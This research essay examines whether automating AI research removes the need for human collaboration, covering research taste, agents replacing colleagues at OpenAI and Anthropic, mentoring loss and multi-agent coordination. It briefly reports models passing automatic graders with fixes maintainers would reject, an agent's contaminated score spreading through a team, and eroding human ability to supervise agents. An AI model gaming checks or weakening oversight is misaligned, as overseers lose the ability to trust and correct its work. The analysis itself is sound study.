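Reinforcement learning can also teach a model things that no one has recorded. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. To teach debugging, for example, an engineer could insert a fault into a working program that trains a language model. If the model fixes the fault, the program works again, so a computer can score the attempt without an expert.

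Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback. That weakens one of Collins and Thorne's main arguments, which is that models seem to grow cleverer because people write more, and agree more, about questions the models once got wrong, or because people add corrections by hand. This may well explain why chatbots stopped failing a well-known puzzle after it was widely discussed online, but it can't explain what a model learns from its own successful attempts at a task that nobody has written about.

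Learning to judge which small-scale results will hold at a larger scale takes a lot of computing power because it requires real experiments. An AI system could test 50 changes on small language models, predict which will help a model that takes 100 times as much computing power to train, and then try ten of them at that size. If each small run uses one unit of computing power, the small runs would use 50 units and the large ones 1,000, so about 95% of the computing power would go to getting ten results.

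Examples are even rarer at the largest scale, because training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but it is unclear how often this works for new ideas. Human researchers have seen just as few of these large runs, but an AI researcher would have the advantage of being able to study every one in detail.

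Research taste probably requires all these methods, and the boldest decisions are the hardest to learn from. A model can practise thousands of times on choices between two small changes. But very few decisions resemble the one to train GPT-3, and it may take years to find out whether such a decision was right.

### Tests of debugging and research taste

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that models can acquire some research taste. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, citing a June 2025 study by Wen, Si and colleagues, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They also cite a June 2026 report from Anthropic as evidence that models can sometimes judge better than experts which next steps in a project are worth taking.

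Both results concern choosing between options, which two of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had expected to be the hard part. They don't show that a model would have generated the best option, or would choose an idea that most experts dismiss. They also come from particular situations, and a model that predicts well in a busy area of research may do worse in one with few earlier results to learn from.

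Debugging has proved harder for AI than the interviewees' distinction between ideas and execution might suggest. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, although those tasks take people hours or days. Part of research taste may therefore be easier for a model to learn than some of the technical work, possibly because published papers contain many examples of ideas and their results but rarely describe the work of finding a bug.

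### The argument that practice data don't exist

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce an AI system that outdoes people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
2. For most kinds of work, the available text describes or comments on the work but doesn't record people doing it.
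3. Simulations can't fill the gap, because their designers don't know how real customers, opponents or voters would respond.
4. So AI systems must learn most skills through use in the real world, which is slow and expensive.

Reed compares training today's language models to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Coding is the main exception, because programs are themselves text and the internet contains an enormous number of them.

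Reed argues that needing far fewer examples won't help future models when there are none. Reed also doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could develop a model that learns on the job, as a capable person does in a new position, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which version learned best.

These answers are somewhat persuasive for selling, negotiating or running for office, but much less so for AI research. AI research consists largely of code and experiments on computers, so it shares most of what makes coding an exception. An AI system doing this research also doesn't need to simulate its subject. When it trains a small language model to test an idea, it is doing real research and producing new data. Reed's argument gives a good reason to doubt that skill in AI research would quickly spread to other work, but it doesn't show that AI systems can't learn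 AI research.

One piece of Reed's evidence does apply to AI research. SWE-Bench is a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted. Like the baker who knows which loaves are acceptable, the maintainers have standards that the test doesn't measure, so a model could practise on the test indefinitely without learning those standards.

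An AI company can reduce this problem by training its models on its engineers' decisions to accept or reject changes. But those decisions take engineers' time, at least until a model can judge changes as well as they do, so the models would learn more slowly than they would by practicing against an automatic test.

### Why laboratory science is different

An AI system that had read everything about sapphire would still have needed a person to grease the thread. Each measurement of a good crystal took about 20 minutes, after more than an hour of pumping out air, so nobody could have run thousands of attempts overnight. The most useful signs, such as how the band of grease looked on the crystal, weren't recorded in any log.

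*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, tested whether AI advice could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Collins's studies would lead us to expect this result, since written advice often fails to tell beginners what to look for or how much care to take. But we can't tell from the trial whether the advice was missing something or the novices lacked the skill to follow it. The novices also used models that are now more than a year old. An experienced biologist might benefit more, and so might a novice with a newer model that could watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened.

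Bench science also gives AI systems slower feedback to learn from. Chan and colleagues write that agents in AI research can quickly test a change and see whether it helped, while results in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive. One of Forethought's interviewees made a similar point about robotics and fusion, and suggested that abundant AI labour might be best used to design laboratories that return physical results much faster.

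Such laboratories might need less tacit knowledge as well. Collins observes that scientists often stop needing a difficult skill once someone builds equipment that does the difficult part, and he expected this to happen with the sapphire measurements. Collins and Thorne name molecular biology as a field where machines could contribute at the frontier, because its researchers agree so closely on their methods. But someone still has to develop and build the equipment, and until then an AI biologist would depend on people with practised manual skills, whereas an AI researcher working on language models would not.

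## Are AI systems already taking the place of colleagues?

A researcher who gets stuck can ask a colleague or an AI agent, which is an AI system that can edit files and run programs as well as answer questions. The leading AI companies are a good place to see which one researchers choose, because their staff get the newest models first and do almost all their work on computers. However, these companies mostly measure how much work agents do. That doesn't show whether agents replace contact with colleagues, because an agent may be writing code a researcher would otherwise have written herself, rather than answering questions she would otherwise have asked a colleague.

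### Fewer requests for help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the clearest sign that agents are replacing contact between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

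This is better evidence than a survey because it records what researchers did rather than what they remember. The researchers were also running more experiments, which should have led to more requests for help. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, which would explain the fall in requests. But more reliable infrastructure would also have reduced requests, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two causes.

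Agents in OpenAI's research organisation now also run for more hours than people work. Their total running time was below the total hours people worked before June 2026, but by mid-August it had reached 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. That isn't equivalent to 3.1 extra colleagues per person, because an agent may spend hours on something a person would do quickly or wouldn't do at all.

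OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents produced more in every phase in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text they produced. Text volume understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

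### How much agents finish on their own

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents had completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The models improved over this period, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

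Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users, according to the technology site TechRadar (Udinmwen, 2026). In the invented project from the opening section, the engineer could reasonably ask an agent to watch a run overnight, which she might once have asked the statistician to do. The 79% figure doesn't show that the agent has his sense of when a run is about to collapse, because some monitoring tasks may require only noticing that a run has stopped.

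Suppose the engineer delegates ten tasks of two to four hours each. At the October rate, agents would finish four or five unaided. She would have to find out which ones, then correct or redo the rest. Longer tasks need more attention. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

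One person often supervises several agents at once. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their typical daily peak. (How well agents work with one another is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months' use of the most advanced agents, and the median answer was 40%. This is the most direct comparison between agents and colleagues in any of the company data. But the trade was hypothetical, and three months is too short to feel the full loss of a colleague. The American life scientists who lost a star coauthor took three or four years to show a clear decline.

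Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. These ratings would be more convincing if people had also rated a sample of the tasks, since Claude was in effect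 grading its own contribution.

The research organisation METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI was speeding up the company's progress mainly by helping researchers, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

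### What Anthropic's staff said about each other

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, an older study, is the best source on whom people talk to, which neither the index nor the task success rates measure. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for the study in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them.

People had started going to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, but also asked far more questions than before, so their contact with colleagues may have fallen by less than 80 to 90%. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 30 in total, 85% of them to Claude, still asks colleagues four or five. Another employee depended on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial and still talked to people about it.

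About half of those interviewed reported no change in how they collaborated with their team. One engineer still met people to share context and choose directions, and expected this to continue while Claude took over the work he used to do alone. Others worked with Claude far more than with any colleague. Some liked no longer having to take up colleagues' time, while some missed the company.

Employees who felt strongly about Claude were probably more likely to answer Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*. The survey wasn't anonymous, since it asks for respondents' names, and staff at an AI company might well exaggerate how useful its product is. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about another Anthropic staff survey, which the company cited in a risk report. METR criticized that survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. These problems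 make employees' estimates of their own productivity unreliable, but they matter less here, because employees presumably know whether they ask Claude or a colleague first.

The study is also old for this field, since the best models available to the staff were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. More than half of respondents could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Requests for help fell at OpenAI a year later, which suggests that the shift has continued, at least for technical questions.

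### Experiments with and without a human partner

Company data can't show how well someone would have done with a colleague instead of an AI system. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his coauthors tested this in a field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). They randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

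The researchers measured quality in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a human partner therefore raised quality by 0.24 for people without AI, but only by about 0.02 for people with it.

AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another field would have contributed. Without it, research and development staff tended to suggest technical solutions, and commercial staff suggested commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced proposals that balanced the two.

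Even so, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas that ranked in the top tenth. If contact matters mainly for exceptional work, as some of the evidence on cities and patents suggests, the average score understates what the second person added. The experiment also gave partners only one short task, which left them little time to benefit from each other. Most of what they needed was general business knowledge that a language model already had, whereas the statistician is valuable to the engineer because of years of training runs he never wrote about.

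In a related experiment, reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had people make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those who worked with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. People working with an agent also sent fewer social messages. That saves time in an experiment, but colleagues who work together for years may need some of those messages to get to know each other.

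### Which jobs of contact have agents taken over?

Agents do more to reduce the need for a collaborator than to help people find one. A back-end engineer at Anthropic, who normally works on the parts of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude, which surprised the designers. Previously, he would have needed a designer's help. The engineer in the invented project might ask an agent to do the statistics and never look for a statistician.

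This works when someone knows which skill they lack. The Harvard scientists who found partners at an evening event often first learned there what the other person was working on, and an agent that only answers questions doesn't replace that kind of meeting. An agent with access to everyone's project notes could suggest introductions, but none of the company figures measure this.

Agents now pass on much of the ordinary technical knowledge that researchers used to get from colleagues. Much of this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, such as how to restart a failed job on the company's servers. Falling attendance at office hours suggests that researchers can now get a lot of it without meeting anyone.

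Knowledge specific to a team is harder to replace. One Anthropic employee knew a great deal about how their team's code worked that Claude didn't, and found it quicker to do a task themselves than to explain it all. They called this the "cold start problem". Anthropic's staff also kept design decisions for themselves when these required taste or knowledge of the organisation.

People can reduce the cold start problem by writing instructions for their agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use "skills", which let people share instructions for complex workflows. A researcher who writes a skill codifies some of her tacit knowledge, though only what she can put into words. She has more reason to do this than when the only readers were future colleagues, because she benefits herself the next time she gives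 an agent the same task.

The way researchers form ideas is changing quickly, and the evidence differs between ordinary science and AI companies. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. According to OpenAI's summary page, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% used it to develop research ideas.

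That second use resembles the engineer trying out her hunches on the statistician at a whiteboard. But it isn't clear whether these scientists talked to colleagues less or just got an extra round of criticism first. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they probably use AI more than most scientists.

At OpenAI, the source of ideas seems to have changed within one generation of models. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are only a few recollections, and helping to generate an insight could mean many things, including running the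 experiment that suggested it. But they are a reason not to assume that planning will remain a small share of agents' output.

Deciding what to trust is still mostly up to people. OpenAI's interviewees complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", or large amounts of poor-quality output. Anthropic's staff mainly delegated work that they could easily check or that wouldn't matter much if it went wrong, as a manager might with a new employee. They came to trust Claude somewhat as it proved reliable, and gave it harder work. But each person has to decide how much to rely on the agents, and colleagues who use that person's results have to trust that decision too.

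Agents provide some of the motivation that colleagues used to. Several Anthropic employees found it easier to start tasks they had been putting off, and one kept going with problems they would previously have abandoned. This motivation might have helped the engineer and the statistician through two months of failed experiments, but it wouldn't have persuaded the statistician's manager to let him continue.

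### Mentoring and the judgement that agents still need

Replacing colleagues with AI could do its most lasting harm to the training of newcomers. In the studies of German dismissals and of software engineers, newcomers depended on the people around them much more than established staff did. If junior researchers now take their questions to agents, they may lose contact with colleagues when it matters most.

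Anthropic's interviews suggest that AI systems have begun to take the place of colleagues. Several people said that Claude was coaching junior staff in place of senior engineers. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them less often, but added that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. An agent is also available at any hour, and people needn't feel embarrassed about asking it the same question twice.

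But mentors also raise problems that a newcomer wouldn't think to ask about. When the engineer in the invented project reviews the graduate's code, she may point out a flaw in an experiment that the graduate thought was finished. A graduate who only asks an agent questions is like the visitors to the British laser laboratories, who learned little if they didn't know what to ask. She could ask the agent to review all her work, which would help if its judgement were as good as the engineer's.

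Junior researchers may also miss what people learn from struggling with a problem, because Claude often goes straight to the fault when debugging. An Anthropic employee pointed out that someone who debugs a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, and comes to understand the whole system along the way.

These losses could weaken the judgement that partly automated research depends on. The argument runs as follows.

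1. Agents still make mistakes, so people have to check their work.
2. People learn to spot those mistakes mainly by doing the work themselves and having experienced colleagues correct them.
3. Agents now do much of that work and answer many of the questions that led to those corrections.
4. So fewer people will be able to check agents' work well.

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires skills that people may lose by using it. A security engineer there gave the example of Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest, and said that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

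The second premise is the weakest. Programmers once had to manage a computer's memory by hand, and most now do good work without knowing how. Checking agents' work may likewise be a separate skill, which people learn best by doing a lot of it. The experienced engineers quoted in the study also learned their trade before agents existed, so they may be inclined to think their way of learning is necessary.

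Giving feedback takes up experienced people's time, as it did at the online retailer, so senior researchers would get more time for their own work if agents took over some of it. A company would see this gain within weeks, while any shortage of good judgement might take years to appear. Companies racing to release the next model may therefore cut mentoring more than is good for them.

How much the shortage would matter depends on how long agents need supervision. Even the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would work under human supervision. A graduate who joined in late 2026 would have less than a year and a half to develop before then. If agents soon become better than people at judging research, the fact that she never learned to do it will make little difference to the pace of progress. If they need supervision for another ten years, she should be one of the supervisors,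 and each supervisor will probably be responsible for far more agents than today. One Anthropic employee worried less about being unable to do tasks independently than about being unable to use AI safely for them, which is a reason to preserve human judgement even if research no longer needs it.

Some engineers at Anthropic sometimes practise without Claude to maintain their skills. That is easier for someone who already has those skills than for a graduate who would look slow beside everyone else. Companies could find out whether newcomers are falling behind by planting errors in agents' work and recording who notices them. They would need to match people by years of experience and compare those who started before agents became common with those who started after.

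## Do teams of AI agents have coordination limits of their own?

The agents discussed so far mostly work for people, but companies also run teams of agents that divide a task, exchange results and combine their work. Such teams would do most of the work in fully automated research. If copies of a model interfere with each other's work, automation will replace the in-person collaboration bottleneck with a different one.

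### What changes when colleagues are copies

Copies of a model start a project with the same knowledge and need no travel or training, whereas people who start one together have read different papers and need weeks to find out what the others know. The copies can also keep a complete record of one another's work, which no group of people could do.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one model to work together as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, and they all communicate on a Slack-like message board. The copies share weights, so a "data engineer" differs from a "quantitative analyst" only in the instructions it received and the work it has done since. Any agent can read everything a teammate has done.

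The training also removed rivalry over credit, because it rewarded every agent for the whole organisation's result. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%.

Sharing a reward didn't teach the agents to rely on each other in every situation, though. Zarov and colleagues also had them play a stag hunt, in which each player chooses between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that requires enough others to make the same choice. The share who tried for the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56% during training. Their reasoning didn't become more selfish, but they worried more that the others wouldn't join in. This model may not be a good guide to a leading company's agents, because it is well behind the best models and had not trained on this game, but a copy still has to guess what the other copies will do.

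### One task, ten agents

Suppose the engineer from the opening section gives ten agents her old problem of finding a better order for training text. They have a day, a shared forum and a program that trains a small language model on any order they propose and reports the model's error.

The ten agents start duplicating work within minutes. They all know the same literature, so most decide to put easy texts first and hard ones later. Unless they divide up the possibilities, the company pays for nearly the same experiment six or seven times. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found 41% to 50% overlap between agents' work in teams that communicated, although they define overlap in two different ways. Some duplication is useful, since a repeated experiment can expose a mistake.

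By midday the forum contains hundreds of posts. All ten agents can open the complete record, but none can fit all of it in its context, the limited amount of text an agent can take into account at once. Reading also uses computing power. *Stateless Language Agents*, a 2026 paper on automated research, examines an earlier system in which the coordinating agent read about 99,000 tokens (word fragments) on an average call, compared with 8,000 at the start of a fresh session.

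Agents on a team write each other summaries, which lose detail. One agent reports that grouping texts by topic doesn't work but leaves out that it tried only very large groups, so nobody tries small ones. Kim and colleagues call this loss part of a "coordination tax", because a single agent has its whole history available while a team has to compress that history into messages. The essay on fully automated firms predicted that copies would avoid this loss by exchanging their internal representations directly, but the agents in these experiments still write to each other in words, much as people do.

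In the afternoon another agent announces a spectacular result. It has accidentally included some of the test text in the training text, so its score is meaningless, but six others drop their own ideas to build on it. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual run in which six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. That solution had a verified score, but a bug that fooled the scoring program could have spread in the same way.

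*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs on tasks that included coding, medicine and finance. Most failures came from poor group decisions or uncorrected mistakes, rather than from isolated errors in the first round. Many began only after the agents had seen each other's answers, and sometimes the group overrode a minority that was right. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion fixes an error. *MAADBench* (2026) found that faulty reasoning and errors passed on from earlier steps were the main causes of failure in all five models it tested.

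When four agents have each found a real improvement, someone has to combine them. Two of the improvements may do the same thing, or one may cancel another. Four changes can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. The team can't do a training run for every combination, so an agent has to judge which ones are worth testing.

### How much time coordination takes

In Zarov and colleagues' organisations, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. They compare two simple models of how this share grows. If each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of an agent's time, and all n agents talk to each other, the share is

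c(n − 1).

If they communicate only up and down a hierarchy, it is

2c(n − 1)/n.

If communicating with one other agent takes 3% of an agent's time, each agent in a team of ten who all talk to each other spends 27% of its time communicating. In a team of 40, each would need 117%, which is impossible. In a hierarchy, the average stays below 6% however many agents there are, although agents that coordinate many others can still be overloaded.

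The measured share followed the hierarchy's curve much more closely. During training, the chief executive began appointing lead engineers, who rose from about 1% to 11% of hires on software projects. Teams that barely coordinated scored below average, as did teams that coordinated heavily.

Better design can reduce some of this overhead. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinating agent used less than 1% of all tokens, compared with 8% to 11% in the earlier system. That figure leaves out the time the other agents spend reading its advice, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30%.

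### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular early agent teams on more than 200 tasks. They found that the teams often did little better than a single agent on standard tests, with failure rates between 41% and 87%. They sorted the failures into 14 types, including badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results.

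Kim and colleagues found that how well a team of agents performs depends heavily on the type of task. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while another read the news.

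On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and finished. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did almost the same as single agents.

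AI research includes work that can be done in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. The ten agents can test ten orders of text at the same time, but they can't choose tomorrow's experiments until they have seen today's results. A company that mainly needs to test many variations will therefore gain more from a large team than a company waiting for a long training run to finish.

Newer models have made several of these numbers obsolete. Cemri and colleagues measured their failure rates on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested were from the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and the teams had at most four agents. Tests with much larger teams have since found substantial gains. *Agensh* (2026) gave agents six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 33.9% of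 the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Returns were diminishing, but the last eightfold increase in agents still added about four percentage points.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had reported a much worse result in April. When teams grew from 10 to 20 agents, GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95% to 30%, even though agents lost nothing by helping teammates. Total output generally still rose for competent models. The models in that study are now old, and the task was quite different from writing software, so the improvement since then may be smaller than the contrast suggests.

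Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was little room left for improvement. This finding has held up better, though I would not apply the exact threshold to newer models. Wang and colleagues likewise found that teams using a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less on tasks that were easy for it. As models improve, teams may therefore become less useful for today's tasks and more useful for tasks that are currently out of reach.

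Training can also teach models to work in teams. When Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training into the same kind of organisation, each model's scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The trained model did better as an organisation than alone on 12 of the 16, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. A single agent that could use as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of that gain but took roughly three times as long. For research, the time saved may be more valuable than the higher scores, because the next experiment can start earlier.

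Results on AI research itself are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on the one that involved improving a small language model. Progress still levelled off when agents could communicate. On another task, a team whose agents periodically restarted without their history finished 15% ahead of agents working in parallel. A long record can apparently keep agents stuck on old ideas, so a larger context might not solve the problem.

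*AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Agents that shared their results and had different roles wrote kernels with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those from independent agents. They also beat agents that shared results but didn't have separate roles. However, many research questions have no measure of success as simple as a kernel's running time.

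### Ten small teams or one large one

Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working separately, as one team, and as ten teams of ten. The 12 tasks included writing kernels, formalising mathematics and improving machine-learning methods. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt so the researchers could keep the best.

Ten teams of ten did best overall. They beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried one team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The team of 100 also did worse than a team of 64 on all four.

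Their explanation uses a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 should therefore score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. Working together raises the average, while having several teams gives the company several chances of an unusually good result. One team of 100 gets only one chance.

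In a large team, agents also copy each other until they all pursue the same solution. But a flaw in the forum may have made large teams look worse. For teams of 64 and 100, its index showed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, so useful older results were harder to find. The best team size could well be larger with better software. The researchers also ran only one to five teams of each larger size.

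*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Since that measures cost, a company in a hurry might still pay for a larger team.

Teams of agents did worse with a manager in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the others had to wait for it and could share findings only through it. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5.

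This seems to conflict with the rise of lead engineers in Zarov and colleagues' organisations. But those leads mostly wrote code. Only 6.5% of their actions were coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Teammates could read the lead's work directly and talk to each other. A hierarchy may work well as long as information doesn't have to pass through the person or agent at the top.

The largest known example also used separate groups. In September 2026, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, settling one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers carried ideas from one group of agents to another, and one of them, Dan Roberts, compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says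 it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. OpenAI did not do a comparison run without people, so we don't know whether they were necessary. But a company would have to automate choosing which ideas to pass on, which Wang and colleagues' teams never tried because they were completely separate.

### A hundred Einsteins

Separate groups are less useful if they all have the same ideas. Trammell argues that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies would share biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

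Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of thinking of the idea that solves a problem. If researchers think independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 19% for two researchers and 65% for ten. A hundred copies of an AI researcher that always think of exactly the same ideas still have only a 10% chance.

Real copies aren't that similar, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and small differences early in a project can lead to different results. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, copies working alone on the same task got widely varying scores. But that variation could come from bugs and luck as much as from different ideas, and only different ideas would address Trammell's worry.

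Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so using agents from several companies might add less variety than one would expect.

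*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores exaggerate the problem, because two answers to the same question are bound to have something in common. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But "time" was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and neither study asked people the same questions, so it's unclear whether people would vary more; many would probably say "river" too.

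Metaphors are also very different from research ideas. Researchers can reject a tired metaphor at once, but they may need weeks to find out that an unpopular hypothesis was right. I think the evidence supports the conclusion that copies are less varied than you'd expect from their number, but it doesn't show how much this slows research.

Trammell himself replies that companies can make models differ. A neural network is much easier to change than a brain, so a company could train some copies on different material or let them learn from different projects for months. He expects AI teams to eventually be more diverse than human teams of the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues also reliably got more varied answers just by changing the prompt.

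A prompt can't guarantee that the additional ideas are good, because an agent told to disagree may produce worse proposals. A company also has an incentive to copy whichever version of an agent scores highest, which gradually removes versions that approach problems differently. In the life sciences, outsiders with different ideas did some of their best work in a subfield after its leading figure died. A company made up of copies has no outsiders unless it creates some and gives them computing power to test ideas that most of the other agents predict will fail.

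### Knowledge that stays inside the company

Engineers spread know-how between companies when they meet people from other companies, change jobs or found a competitor. An AI agent interacts only with the people and agents its company connects it to, and it can't leave to join or start another company.

This could slow the field as a whole. Suppose two companies find different, compatible ways to halve the cost of training a model. If their engineers talk or change jobs, both companies will soon be training at a quarter of the original cost. If nothing gets out, each stays at half until it rediscovers the other's method, using effort that could have gone into something new. A shared forum can prevent this duplicated work within a company, but not between companies. Companies would also miss criticism from people who don't share their assumptions.

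But keeping knowledge inside the leading company could speed up its progress. The company with the most discoveries has the most to lose when employees leave, and it can invest more in training its researchers if it knows they will stay. Trammell says AI models presumably won't leave to start competitors, and that some growth models imply this would help technological development tremendously. The leader would also keep any advantage for longer, because rivals couldn't catch up by hiring its staff.

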